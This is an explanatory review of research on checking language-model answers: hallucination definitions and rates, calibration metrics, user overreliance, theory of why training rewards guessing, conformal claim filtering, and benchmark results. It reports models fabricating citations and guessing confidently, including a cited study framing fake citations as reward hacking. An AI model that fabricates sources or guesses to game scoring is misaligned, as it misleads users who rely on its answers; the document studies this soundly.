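# Making AI Outputs Checkable: The Evidence on Verification, Self-Report, Calibration and Reduced Hallucination

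## What it means to check an AI answer, and how errors and trust are measured

Large language models are programs, trained on very large collections of text, that produce fluent answers to almost any question. Some of those answers are false, and the false ones often read just like the true ones. Anyone who uses a model, whether through a chatbot or a product for lawyers, doctors or programmers, has to decide which answers to act on. Researchers and developers have tried to make that decision easier in four ways: checking the output against something outside the model, having the model report on itself, matching its stated confidence to its accuracy, and getting it to produce fewer falsehoods.

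A legal example shows how these differ. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested several commercial legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered one question by citing a paragraph of the US Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that, it said, makes certain deadlines jurisdictional (roughly, that a court cannot excuse a late filing). That paragraph does not exist. The legal claim is also doubtful, since the Supreme Court held in 2004 that deadlines under a related provision were not jurisdictional.

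A lawyer who receives this answer can open the rules and look for the paragraph. She can also ask the tool how sure it is, read the reasoning it displays, or switch to a tool that is wrong less often.

*Verification* means testing an output against something other than the model's own assurance, such as a source, a software test, a mathematical proof or an expert. Asking a model how confident it is, or reading its reasoning, produces a *self-report*, which is anything a model says about its own confidence, reasoning, internal state or conduct. Self-reports are easy to get, but they come from the same system that made the mistake, so their value depends on whether they match what they describe. A model has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A report about an internal state counts as *introspection*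 only if it is accurate because it depends on that state. A model that has only learnt what such reports usually sound like may be accurate by luck.

The reasoning a tool displays may not be its actual *reasoning trace*, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of the traces instead. Researchers with access to a model's internals can use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations rather than its words, for example to flag a statement that is likely false. A tool that makes fewer errors may know more, or it may be readier to abstain. *Abstention* means declining a question or saying that it does not know, and it makes errors harder to count.

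### False about the world, or unfaithful to a source

These errors are usually called "hallucinations", but the meaning of the word has changed. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the input document did not support, even a true one, and it later came to cover factual errors in general. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses separate terms for the two ideas, "faithfulness" for consistency with a provided source and "factuality" for agreement with knowledge of the world.

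An answer can be true and still contradict the text the model was given. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a similar case in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests. A document says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, the user asks where the document says they took place, and the model answers Paris.

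Bang and colleagues measure hallucination only against a model's input and training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, even if the question is asked after the Paris games took place. This definition suits a developer who wants to find out whether training worked, but it does little to help the person asking, who ends up with a false belief whether or not the error counts as a hallucination. A broader definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. It counts as a hallucination any statement presented as fact that is false or that the cited source does not support. Magesh and colleagues adopted nearly the same definition for legal tools.

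Liu and colleagues argue that every hallucination test makes assumptions about what reference is true, how much of it the model can see, and which source to follow when two conflict. They say a claim that the reference cannot settle should count as unknown. Bang and colleagues instead count unverifiable answers to their short factual questions as hallucinations, reasoning that each question has an answer. Both choices are defensible, but they give different hallucination counts for the same outputs. Because of such differences, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) runs its comparison both on RAGTruth, in which human annotators marked the words that retrieved documents did not support, and on three HalluLens tasks that provide no document.

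Citations can also be wrong. A *reference error* is a citation to a source that does not exist or that nobody can identify, as in the bankruptcy paragraph. A *content error* is a citation to a real source for something it does not say. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer affirming the right to same-sex marriage in the United States. If the answer cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, it is correct and grounded. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is correct but "misgrounded", and they class it as a hallucination. If it cites nothing, it is only incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source.

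An AI tool can make content errors even when the cases it cites are real, so a vendor's claim about citations may promise less than users suppose. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its tool Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues asked the tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real case with a real citation, but another judge had written the opinion. They argue that such errors are potentially more dangerous than invented cases. Searching for the citation exposes an invented case immediately, but catching a misused one requires reading the source, weighing its authority and comparing it with the claim.

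### One set of answers, several hallucination rates

Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them. Model B abstains on 30.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 58 |
| Wrong | 40 | 12 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 40% | 17% |
| Wrong, as a share of all responses that were not correct | 100% | 29% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 46 |

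Both percentages go by the name "hallucination rate". Bang and colleagues use the share of answers given, and report alongside it how often a model refuses questions that it should be able to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, divide by everything that was not correct. If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, their two main measures are

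$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

This hallucination rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or an admission of ignorance, when it failed to get a question right. It is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. A model that answers 99 questions correctly, gets one wrong and never abstains has a rate of 100% by this formula and 1% by the other formula. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. That is a share of the questions the model did not get right, so it doesn't show by itself how many of the model's answers were false.

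The net score punishes guessing, but a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. None came close to doing so, as the lowest share of questions attempted was 42%. The score also assumes that one wrong answer cancels exactly one right answer. If a wrong answer cancels $k$ right ones, model A scores $60-40k$ and model B scores $58-12k$, so B scores higher whenever $k$ exceeds one fourteenth. At $k=5$, which is not extreme for a drug dose or a court filing, B scores −2, and a user who accepted its answers unchecked would do better with no answers at all.

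### Calibrated confidence that does not help

Abstention is a crude signal, and a stated confidence could in principle tell the user more. Take ten answers, each given at 90% confidence, of which seven are right. Confidence is 90%, accuracy is 70%, and the calibration error for this batch is the gap, 20 percentage points. Where answers come at many levels of confidence, researchers sort them into $M$ bins, find the gap in each bin and average the gaps, weighting every bin by its share of the $N$ answers. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) writes the result, the expected calibration error, as

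$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|\mathcal{I}_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{Acc}(m)-\mathrm{Conf}(m)\bigr|,$$

where $|\mathcal{I}_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Add ten answers at 60% confidence, six of them right, and the new bin has no gap, so the error over all twenty is $0.5\times 0.20+0.5\times 0=0.10$.

The figure depends on the number of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers that share a bin partly cancel out. More seriously, a model can reach zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If model A answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and gives "60%" as its confidence each time, it is perfectly calibrated. The user learns that she should probably not use model A for anything important, but she still can't tell which 40 answers are wrong.

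Picking out the wrong answers requires *discrimination*. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), which makes this gap its main theme, finds values of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 in earlier work on realistic factual questions. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. The ten answers at 90% score 0.25. If the model had said 70% each time, its calibration would have been perfect and its Brier score 0.21. If it had said 90% for the seven right answers and 10% for the three wrong ones, the score would have been 0.01, and the user would have known which three to look up.

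### Trust, reliance and false trust

All of these measures describe the model. Separate measures are needed for what users do with its answers, and asking people how much they trust the system is a poor guide to that. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance means acting on the output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, observe that one person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, while another distrusts it but has to use it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people supervising a programming agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects.

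*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong output, and *underreliance* means rejecting a right one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that overreliance is typically unintentional. How often people agree with the system does not measure overreliance, because that count includes agreement with both right and wrong answers. Even agreement with a right answer does not show that the person relied on the AI, since they may have known the answer already. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask people to answer alone first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. The informative cases are those where a person switches from a wrong answer to correct advice, or keeps a right answer despite wrong advice.

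That design does not suit a user who could not have answered alone, which is a common reason for asking an AI system. Palod and colleagues instead had participants judge whether each AI answer was correct, and computed *false trust*, the share of the answers judged correct that were in fact wrong:

$$\text{false trust}=\frac{\text{answers judged correct that are wrong}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}.$$

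This score is close to what a user cares about, but on its own it is a poor way to judge a checker. The four users below each go through model A's 60 right and 40 wrong answers.

| What the user accepts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 40% |
| Four in five, at random | 48 of 60 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 40% |
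| Whatever passes a useful check | 48 of 60 (80%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 17% |
| Almost nothing | 9 of 60 (15%) | 39 of 40 (98%) | 10% |

The user who accepts almost nothing has the lowest false trust but also rejects 51 correct answers. False trust also depends on the quality of the model. Somebody who accepts every answer from model B without checking has a false trust of 17%, the same as the careful checker of model A. Separating the checker's contribution from the model's requires two scores, one for right answers accepted and one for wrong answers caught.

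*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection theory to people working with AI advice. The theory turns this pair of rates into two quantities, sensitivity and the criterion. The criterion is how much evidence a person wants before accepting an answer. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It equals the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, after each is converted to a standard normal score. The user with the useful check accepts 80% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.5. The user who accepts at random accepts 80% of both, which gives a $d'$ of zero. The near-total sceptic has a $d'$ of only about 0.9, despite low false trust.

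An explanation, a confidence label or a list of sources can persuade people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Trust then goes up, and more wrong answers get through. It can also help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which widens the gap between how often they accept each. Overall accuracy can hide which of these happened. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* found that people reached similar accuracy with different AI designs, although one design had lowered the amount of evidence they required.

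### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical results can establish what must happen under certain assumptions, for instance that a given scoring rule rewards guessing, but they rarely show how large the effect is in products people use. Benchmarks can measure the size of effects across many models at low cost. However, their results are specific to the questions tested, and Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their own groupings of models to other questions or levels of difficulty. Published questions also leak into training data, so Bang and colleagues generate new ones for each evaluation. Experiments that change a model's training or prompt and keep the rest fixed are better at isolating causes, but they don't show which outputs a reader would have accepted.

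Experiments with people measure acceptance directly, usually in artificial conditions. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay participants or crowd workers, and about seven simulated the AI system. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of the answers wrong, because few participants would see an error from a nearly perfect model. This design works well for comparing explanations, but the resulting false trust rates do not apply to a tool that is right 95% of the time. Workplace studies involve real professionals and real stakes, but researchers have less control over other variables, and the products keep changing. LexisNexis, for example, had released a second generation of its tool before Magesh and colleagues published the final version of their study. Records of real use, such as court sanctions over invented cases, prove that some errors got past everyone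 who should have caught them. They cannot show what share of errors go uncaught, because nobody files a report when a lawyer fails to find a cited paragraph and deletes the sentence.

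## Theory: why models guess and what a check can guarantee

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination has two ordinary causes. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to a large body of text and produces some false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. Developers then compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

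In one example, Kalai and his coauthors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

### Why true text produces false statements

A model could avoid all errors by repeating random sentences from an error-free text or by always saying "I don't know". But it would then predict text badly, and pretraining rewards good prediction. The proof that good predictors make errors compares producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

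Suppose that half the statements in a test are true ones from the same source as the training text, and the other half come at random from a set $\mathcal{E}$ of plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Label a statement valid if that probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and invalid otherwise. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of the test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), $\mathrm{err}$ the probability that a statement it generates is false, and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid statements. Then

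$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

The factor of two comes from how the test is built. A falsehood that the model labels valid makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. The model can also label a true statement invalid because it gave the statement too little probability. The missing probability goes mostly to falsehoods, since they far outnumber truths.

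That last step works only if the model gives low-probability statements about as much total probability as they have in real text, and $\delta$ measures the difference. Kalai and colleagues call $\delta$ a measure of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities the model assigns to texts, not the confidence it states to a user. Pretraining should make $\delta$ small. If it were large, scaling the probabilities of all the statements above the cut-off up or down would improve the model's predictions, so training would not have finished.

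Birthdays show how strong the bound can be. Only one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about a person gives every date the same probability, so it labels them all invalid and gets half the test wrong. The bound is then about 99.7%, almost exactly how often a random date is wrong. For spelling and grammar, which follow patterns that a model can learn, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is low, so the bound allows a low error rate.

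### Why facts seen once matter

A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only know it from having seen it. To estimate how many such facts are missing from the training text, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next fact is new is roughly the share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once. This works because an item removed from the sample would be new to the rest if and only if it appeared once.

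So in the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw.

The full theorem is weaker than the example suggests. It subtracts three corrections from the share $\mathrm{sr}$ of facts seen once. With 99% probability,

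$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - s(N), \qquad s(N)=\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and $s(N)$ allows for chance in a sample of $N$ training examples. With $\delta=0$ and $\mathrm{sr}=20\%$, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for a hundred million examples but only about 8% for a million. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

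The bound also doesn't cover some well-known errors. Texts mention most publications several times, so few publications should be one-off facts, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They similarly attribute miscounted letters to the way models process text, in chunks of several characters.

The bounds also depend on their assumptions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, proved an earlier version without questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and that Kalai and Vempala removed this dependence by adding an assumption about the probabilities of facts. More fundamentally, all these bounds require a small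 $\delta$. Later training can change the probabilities, and the *Nature* version states that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore explains where errors come from, but it cannot predict how often a finished product will make them.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, which is never less than the score for abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

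They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, and abstaining earns 0. Answering then has an expected score of

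$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p(1-t)-(1-p)t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) A model with an 80% chance of being right expects $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points and should answer. At 70% it expects $0.7-0.3\times3=-0.2$ and should abstain.

Applied to the SimpleQA results, the rule gives these scores per 100 questions:

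| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

Any penalty above about 0.08 points puts GPT-5-mini ahead. Neither model was told about a penalty before answering, so the negative scores reflect their default behaviour, not what they could do if told. Later papers have used the same idea. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests assistants that search a set of documents before answering, sets the penalty at 4 points, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. *I-CALM* (2026), by Zong, Li and colleagues, states in the prompt how answering and abstaining will be scored.

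### How far the incentive argument goes

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use an equivalent rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* and note that it provides an incentive but does not ensure accurate estimates. A model that is 95% confident in its wrong answers will still give them under a penalty of 3.

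The reward for guessing also varies a great deal. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions than for open ones. Blind guessing earns an average of 25 points per 100 questions with four options, but only about 0.3 per 100 questions that ask for a person's birthday. The incentive to guess on open questions therefore comes mainly from partial knowledge. The paper also describes how scoring can shape behaviour more directly than through leaderboards. Developers who train a model on mathematics problems often reward only a matching numerical answer, so the model is never rewarded for declining to answer.

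It is harder to say how much of the guessing in current products is caused by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but they do not measure how much weight developers give it. Their data include a partial counterexample, GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released even though it abstains on 63% of SimpleQA questions and loses accuracy points by doing so. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two empirically. If missing knowledge matters more, new scoring rules will mostly turn wrong answers into abstentions.

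Real users rarely state a threshold, as the *Nature* version acknowledges, and they may not reward abstention either. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident false answers to an admission of ignorance. Better benchmarks would not remove the commercial pressure to satisfy that preference.

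### What the impossibility proofs assume

Some papers make the stronger claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a model as a computable function, a procedure that always finishes and returns an output. They assume a ground truth function that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. A model hallucinates if, however long it trains, at least one of its outputs differs from the correct one.

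The proof uses Cantor's diagonalisation method. Suppose the rows of a table are all the models in some class, including every stage of their training, and the columns are all possible inputs. We can then construct a ground truth that differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on down the diagonal, so every model in the table is wrong on at least one input. A variation of this construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

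The result is correct, but it depends on a truth constructed to make the models fail. It shows that every model fails on some possible truth, not that it must fail on questions about medicine or law. Infinitely many errors may also be rare in practice. For example, infinitely many possible questions are longer than a million characters, but hardly anyone asks one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar argument, and notes that computers are very useful even though they cannot compute most mathematical functions.

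The definitions also leave no room for abstention. Each input has one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample of a program that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is useless for most questions, which is the best objection to treating abstention as a full answer to the proofs.

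Imamura makes that objection precise by asking how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. In a formal theory of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, some statements are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. Imamura shows that no computable system can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. A system that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that have a proof or a refutation. This limit doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition alone, because a procedure exists that settles every statement. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Imamura doesn't estimate how much a real product would have to leave unanswered.

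### Guaranteeing an error rate by deleting claims

Conformal methods allow some errors but control how often they occur. They leave the model unchanged and delete claims from its answers until what remains meets a chosen error rate.

Suppose a developer wants at most one answer in ten to contain a false claim. She collects 99 typical questions, has the model answer them, splits each answer into claims and asks experts to mark every claim true or false. She also gives each claim a score, such as the model's stated confidence. For each answer, she writes down the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there are none. She sorts these 99 numbers from low to high and takes the 90th as her cut-off. The system then deletes from each new answer every claim that scores at or below the cut-off.

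The new answer has a highest-scoring false claim too, although nobody knows which one it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls at or below the cut-off is therefore at least 90%, and in that case the system has deleted every false claim. With $n$ calibration questions and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the number in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and

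$$\Pr(\text{no false claim remains}) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

This holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores make the method delete more claims, possibly all of them, since an empty answer always meets the target. If the cut-off is 0.85 and an answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, of which only the last is false, the user receives two claims and loses two true ones along with the false one. Stricter targets remove more true claims. For a 1% error rate with 99 questions, the cut-off is the highest score that any false claim received, so a single false claim scored at 0.99 would make the method delete nearly everything.

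The assumption that new questions resemble the old ones, which statisticians call exchangeability, is the weak point in practice. It fails if a developer calibrates a tool on questions from specialists and then opens it to the public. The developer also has to recalibrate when the model changes. Terven and colleagues showed the danger with a learned filter, though it was not a conformal method. After calibration on one set of trivia questions, the filter scored worse on another set than always abstaining would have.

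Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all questions. A 90% success rate could mean 98% on five-sixths of the questions and 50% on the rest, which might be the ones about rare diseases. Terven and colleagues point out a related problem with the version that withholds whole answers. It limits the chance that a question gets a wrong answer, but the error rate among the answers it releases can be higher. A 5% limit allows 50 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, so if the system releases only 200 answers, a quarter of them could be wrong.

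### When a human check pays

A person can check whatever the system releases, but checking takes time. Let $e$ be the error rate, $c$ the chance that a check catches an error, $L$ the loss from accepting one and $C$ the cost of the check. Checking pays if

$$e \times c \times L > C .$$

If an error causes a loss of $L = 1{,}000$ and a check catches a fraction $c = 0.6$ of errors, the check saves an average of $0.05\times0.6\times1{,}000=30$ at a 5% error rate and 6 at a 1% error rate. A check that costs $C = 10$ is therefore worthwhile at the 5% rate but not at the 1% rate. The break-even error rate is $C/(cL)$, or about 1.7% here.

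This creates a problem as models improve. The table assumes a user who checks every answer when checking is worthwhile and none when it isn't.

| Error rate | Value of a check | Does she check, at a cost of 10? | Errors accepted per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | Yes | 20 |
| 2% | 12 | Yes | 8 |
| 1.5% | 9 | No | 15 |
| 1% | 6 | No | 10 |

When the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, the number of errors she accepts almost doubles. Her choice is still sensible, because her average cost per answer, counting losses and checking time, falls from 18 to 15. But someone else who bears part of the loss, such as a patient or client, may be worse off with the better model.

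False alarms further reduce the value of a check. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of right answers and each rejection wastes 100 in repeated work, its net value, before paying for the checker's time, drops by about 5, from 30 to about 25 at a 5% error rate and from 6 to about 1 at a 1% error rate. The catch rate may also fall if the remaining errors are harder to spot. Higher stakes make a check more valuable. With a loss of 100,000 and the original 60% catch rate, a check is worth 600 even at a 1% error rate.

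A user can also check selectively if she has a signal for which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 10 errors, and a confidence signal flags 100 answers that contain 5 of them. Checking all 1,000 costs 10,000 and prevents losses of 6,000. Checking only the flagged answers costs 1,000 and prevents losses of 3,000. Cheaper checks also help. If a software test or a proof checker cut the cost to 0.10 per answer at the same catch rate, checking every answer would be worthwhile until the error rate fell below about one in 6,000.

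## Benchmarks: how often models state falsehoods and how well they know it

Whether a check is worth doing depends on how often the model is wrong. Most published error rates come from benchmarks, and they vary so widely that a single rate can mislead badly. On LongFact, an older test of long factual answers, OpenAI's GPT-5 models made false claims as little as 1% of the time. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites that result but reports that GPT-5 hallucinated in 72% of cases on its own test. The questions in that test were harder, and a claim counted as hallucinated whenever its citation did not support it, even if the claim was true.

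### Hard questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall without web search or other tools. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, then revise or drop any that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so it became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Each question has one short answer, such as a name or a number. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the results. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

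At the launch in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues announced that all but three of the 36 models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, and the best of them, Opus 4.1, had a net score of only 4.8 out of 100. The table gives rough estimates, worked out from the published scores, of how each model's answers divided for three models from the launch and two from version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026.

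| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Launch version* | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| *Version 1.1* | | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
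| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, about a third of GPT-5's, because it abstained on more than half of the questions. When it answered, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5 because it had much less factual knowledge. Haiku gave 22 false answers per 100 questions, compared with GPT-5's 49, but a user would have had no more reason to believe any particular answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

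On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable had the highest accuracy but gave nearly five times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Per 100 questions, Fable gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three on net score despite its hallucination rate of 4%, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

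The two versions are not directly comparable, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain why the best net score rose from 4.8 to 54. Leaked questions probably don't explain the rise either. Jackson and colleagues published a tenth of the original questions, and if developers had trained on them, models should do better on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

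### Long answers with citations

Fan and colleagues imitate a common use of AI systems, in which people ask an open question, read a long answer and then ask something else. Each conversation has three turns, with another model playing the user and writing two follow-up questions. The 950 opening questions cover law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study, and half of the research questions are about obscure papers with 5 to 30 citations. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

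To grade an answer in the first three fields, Fan and colleagues use a program to pick out the claims that have citations, then sample five of them. A model searches the web for each cited source and retrieves its full text, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For example, one answer described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists, but says that reference answers should not change over time.

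The grading is strict. In the legal questions, a real case with the wrong year counts as a reference error, and partial support counts as no support. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the grader reads the whole response and flags it if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The averages below therefore combine three rates per claim with one rate per response.

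| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate. It greatly reduced errors on research and medical questions, where the model otherwise had to recall the contents of particular documents. But it did not help GPT-5.2 with law, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming with search than without.

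Search was best at preventing invented sources. On research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's reference errors from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. Opus's overall error rate with search was 29.6%, so nearly every claim that still failed had a content error. A reader who only confirmed that each source existed would have caught at most 7 of the roughly 30 bad claims in every 100. With search, GPT-5.2 had a similar rate of reference errors, 6.4%, but content errors in 51.6% of its claims. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the models being unable to open PDFs from search results, since many papers are mainly available as PDFs. They also suspect that Opus did better because it cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. If so, Opus's lower error rate came partly from choosing sources that are easier to summarise.

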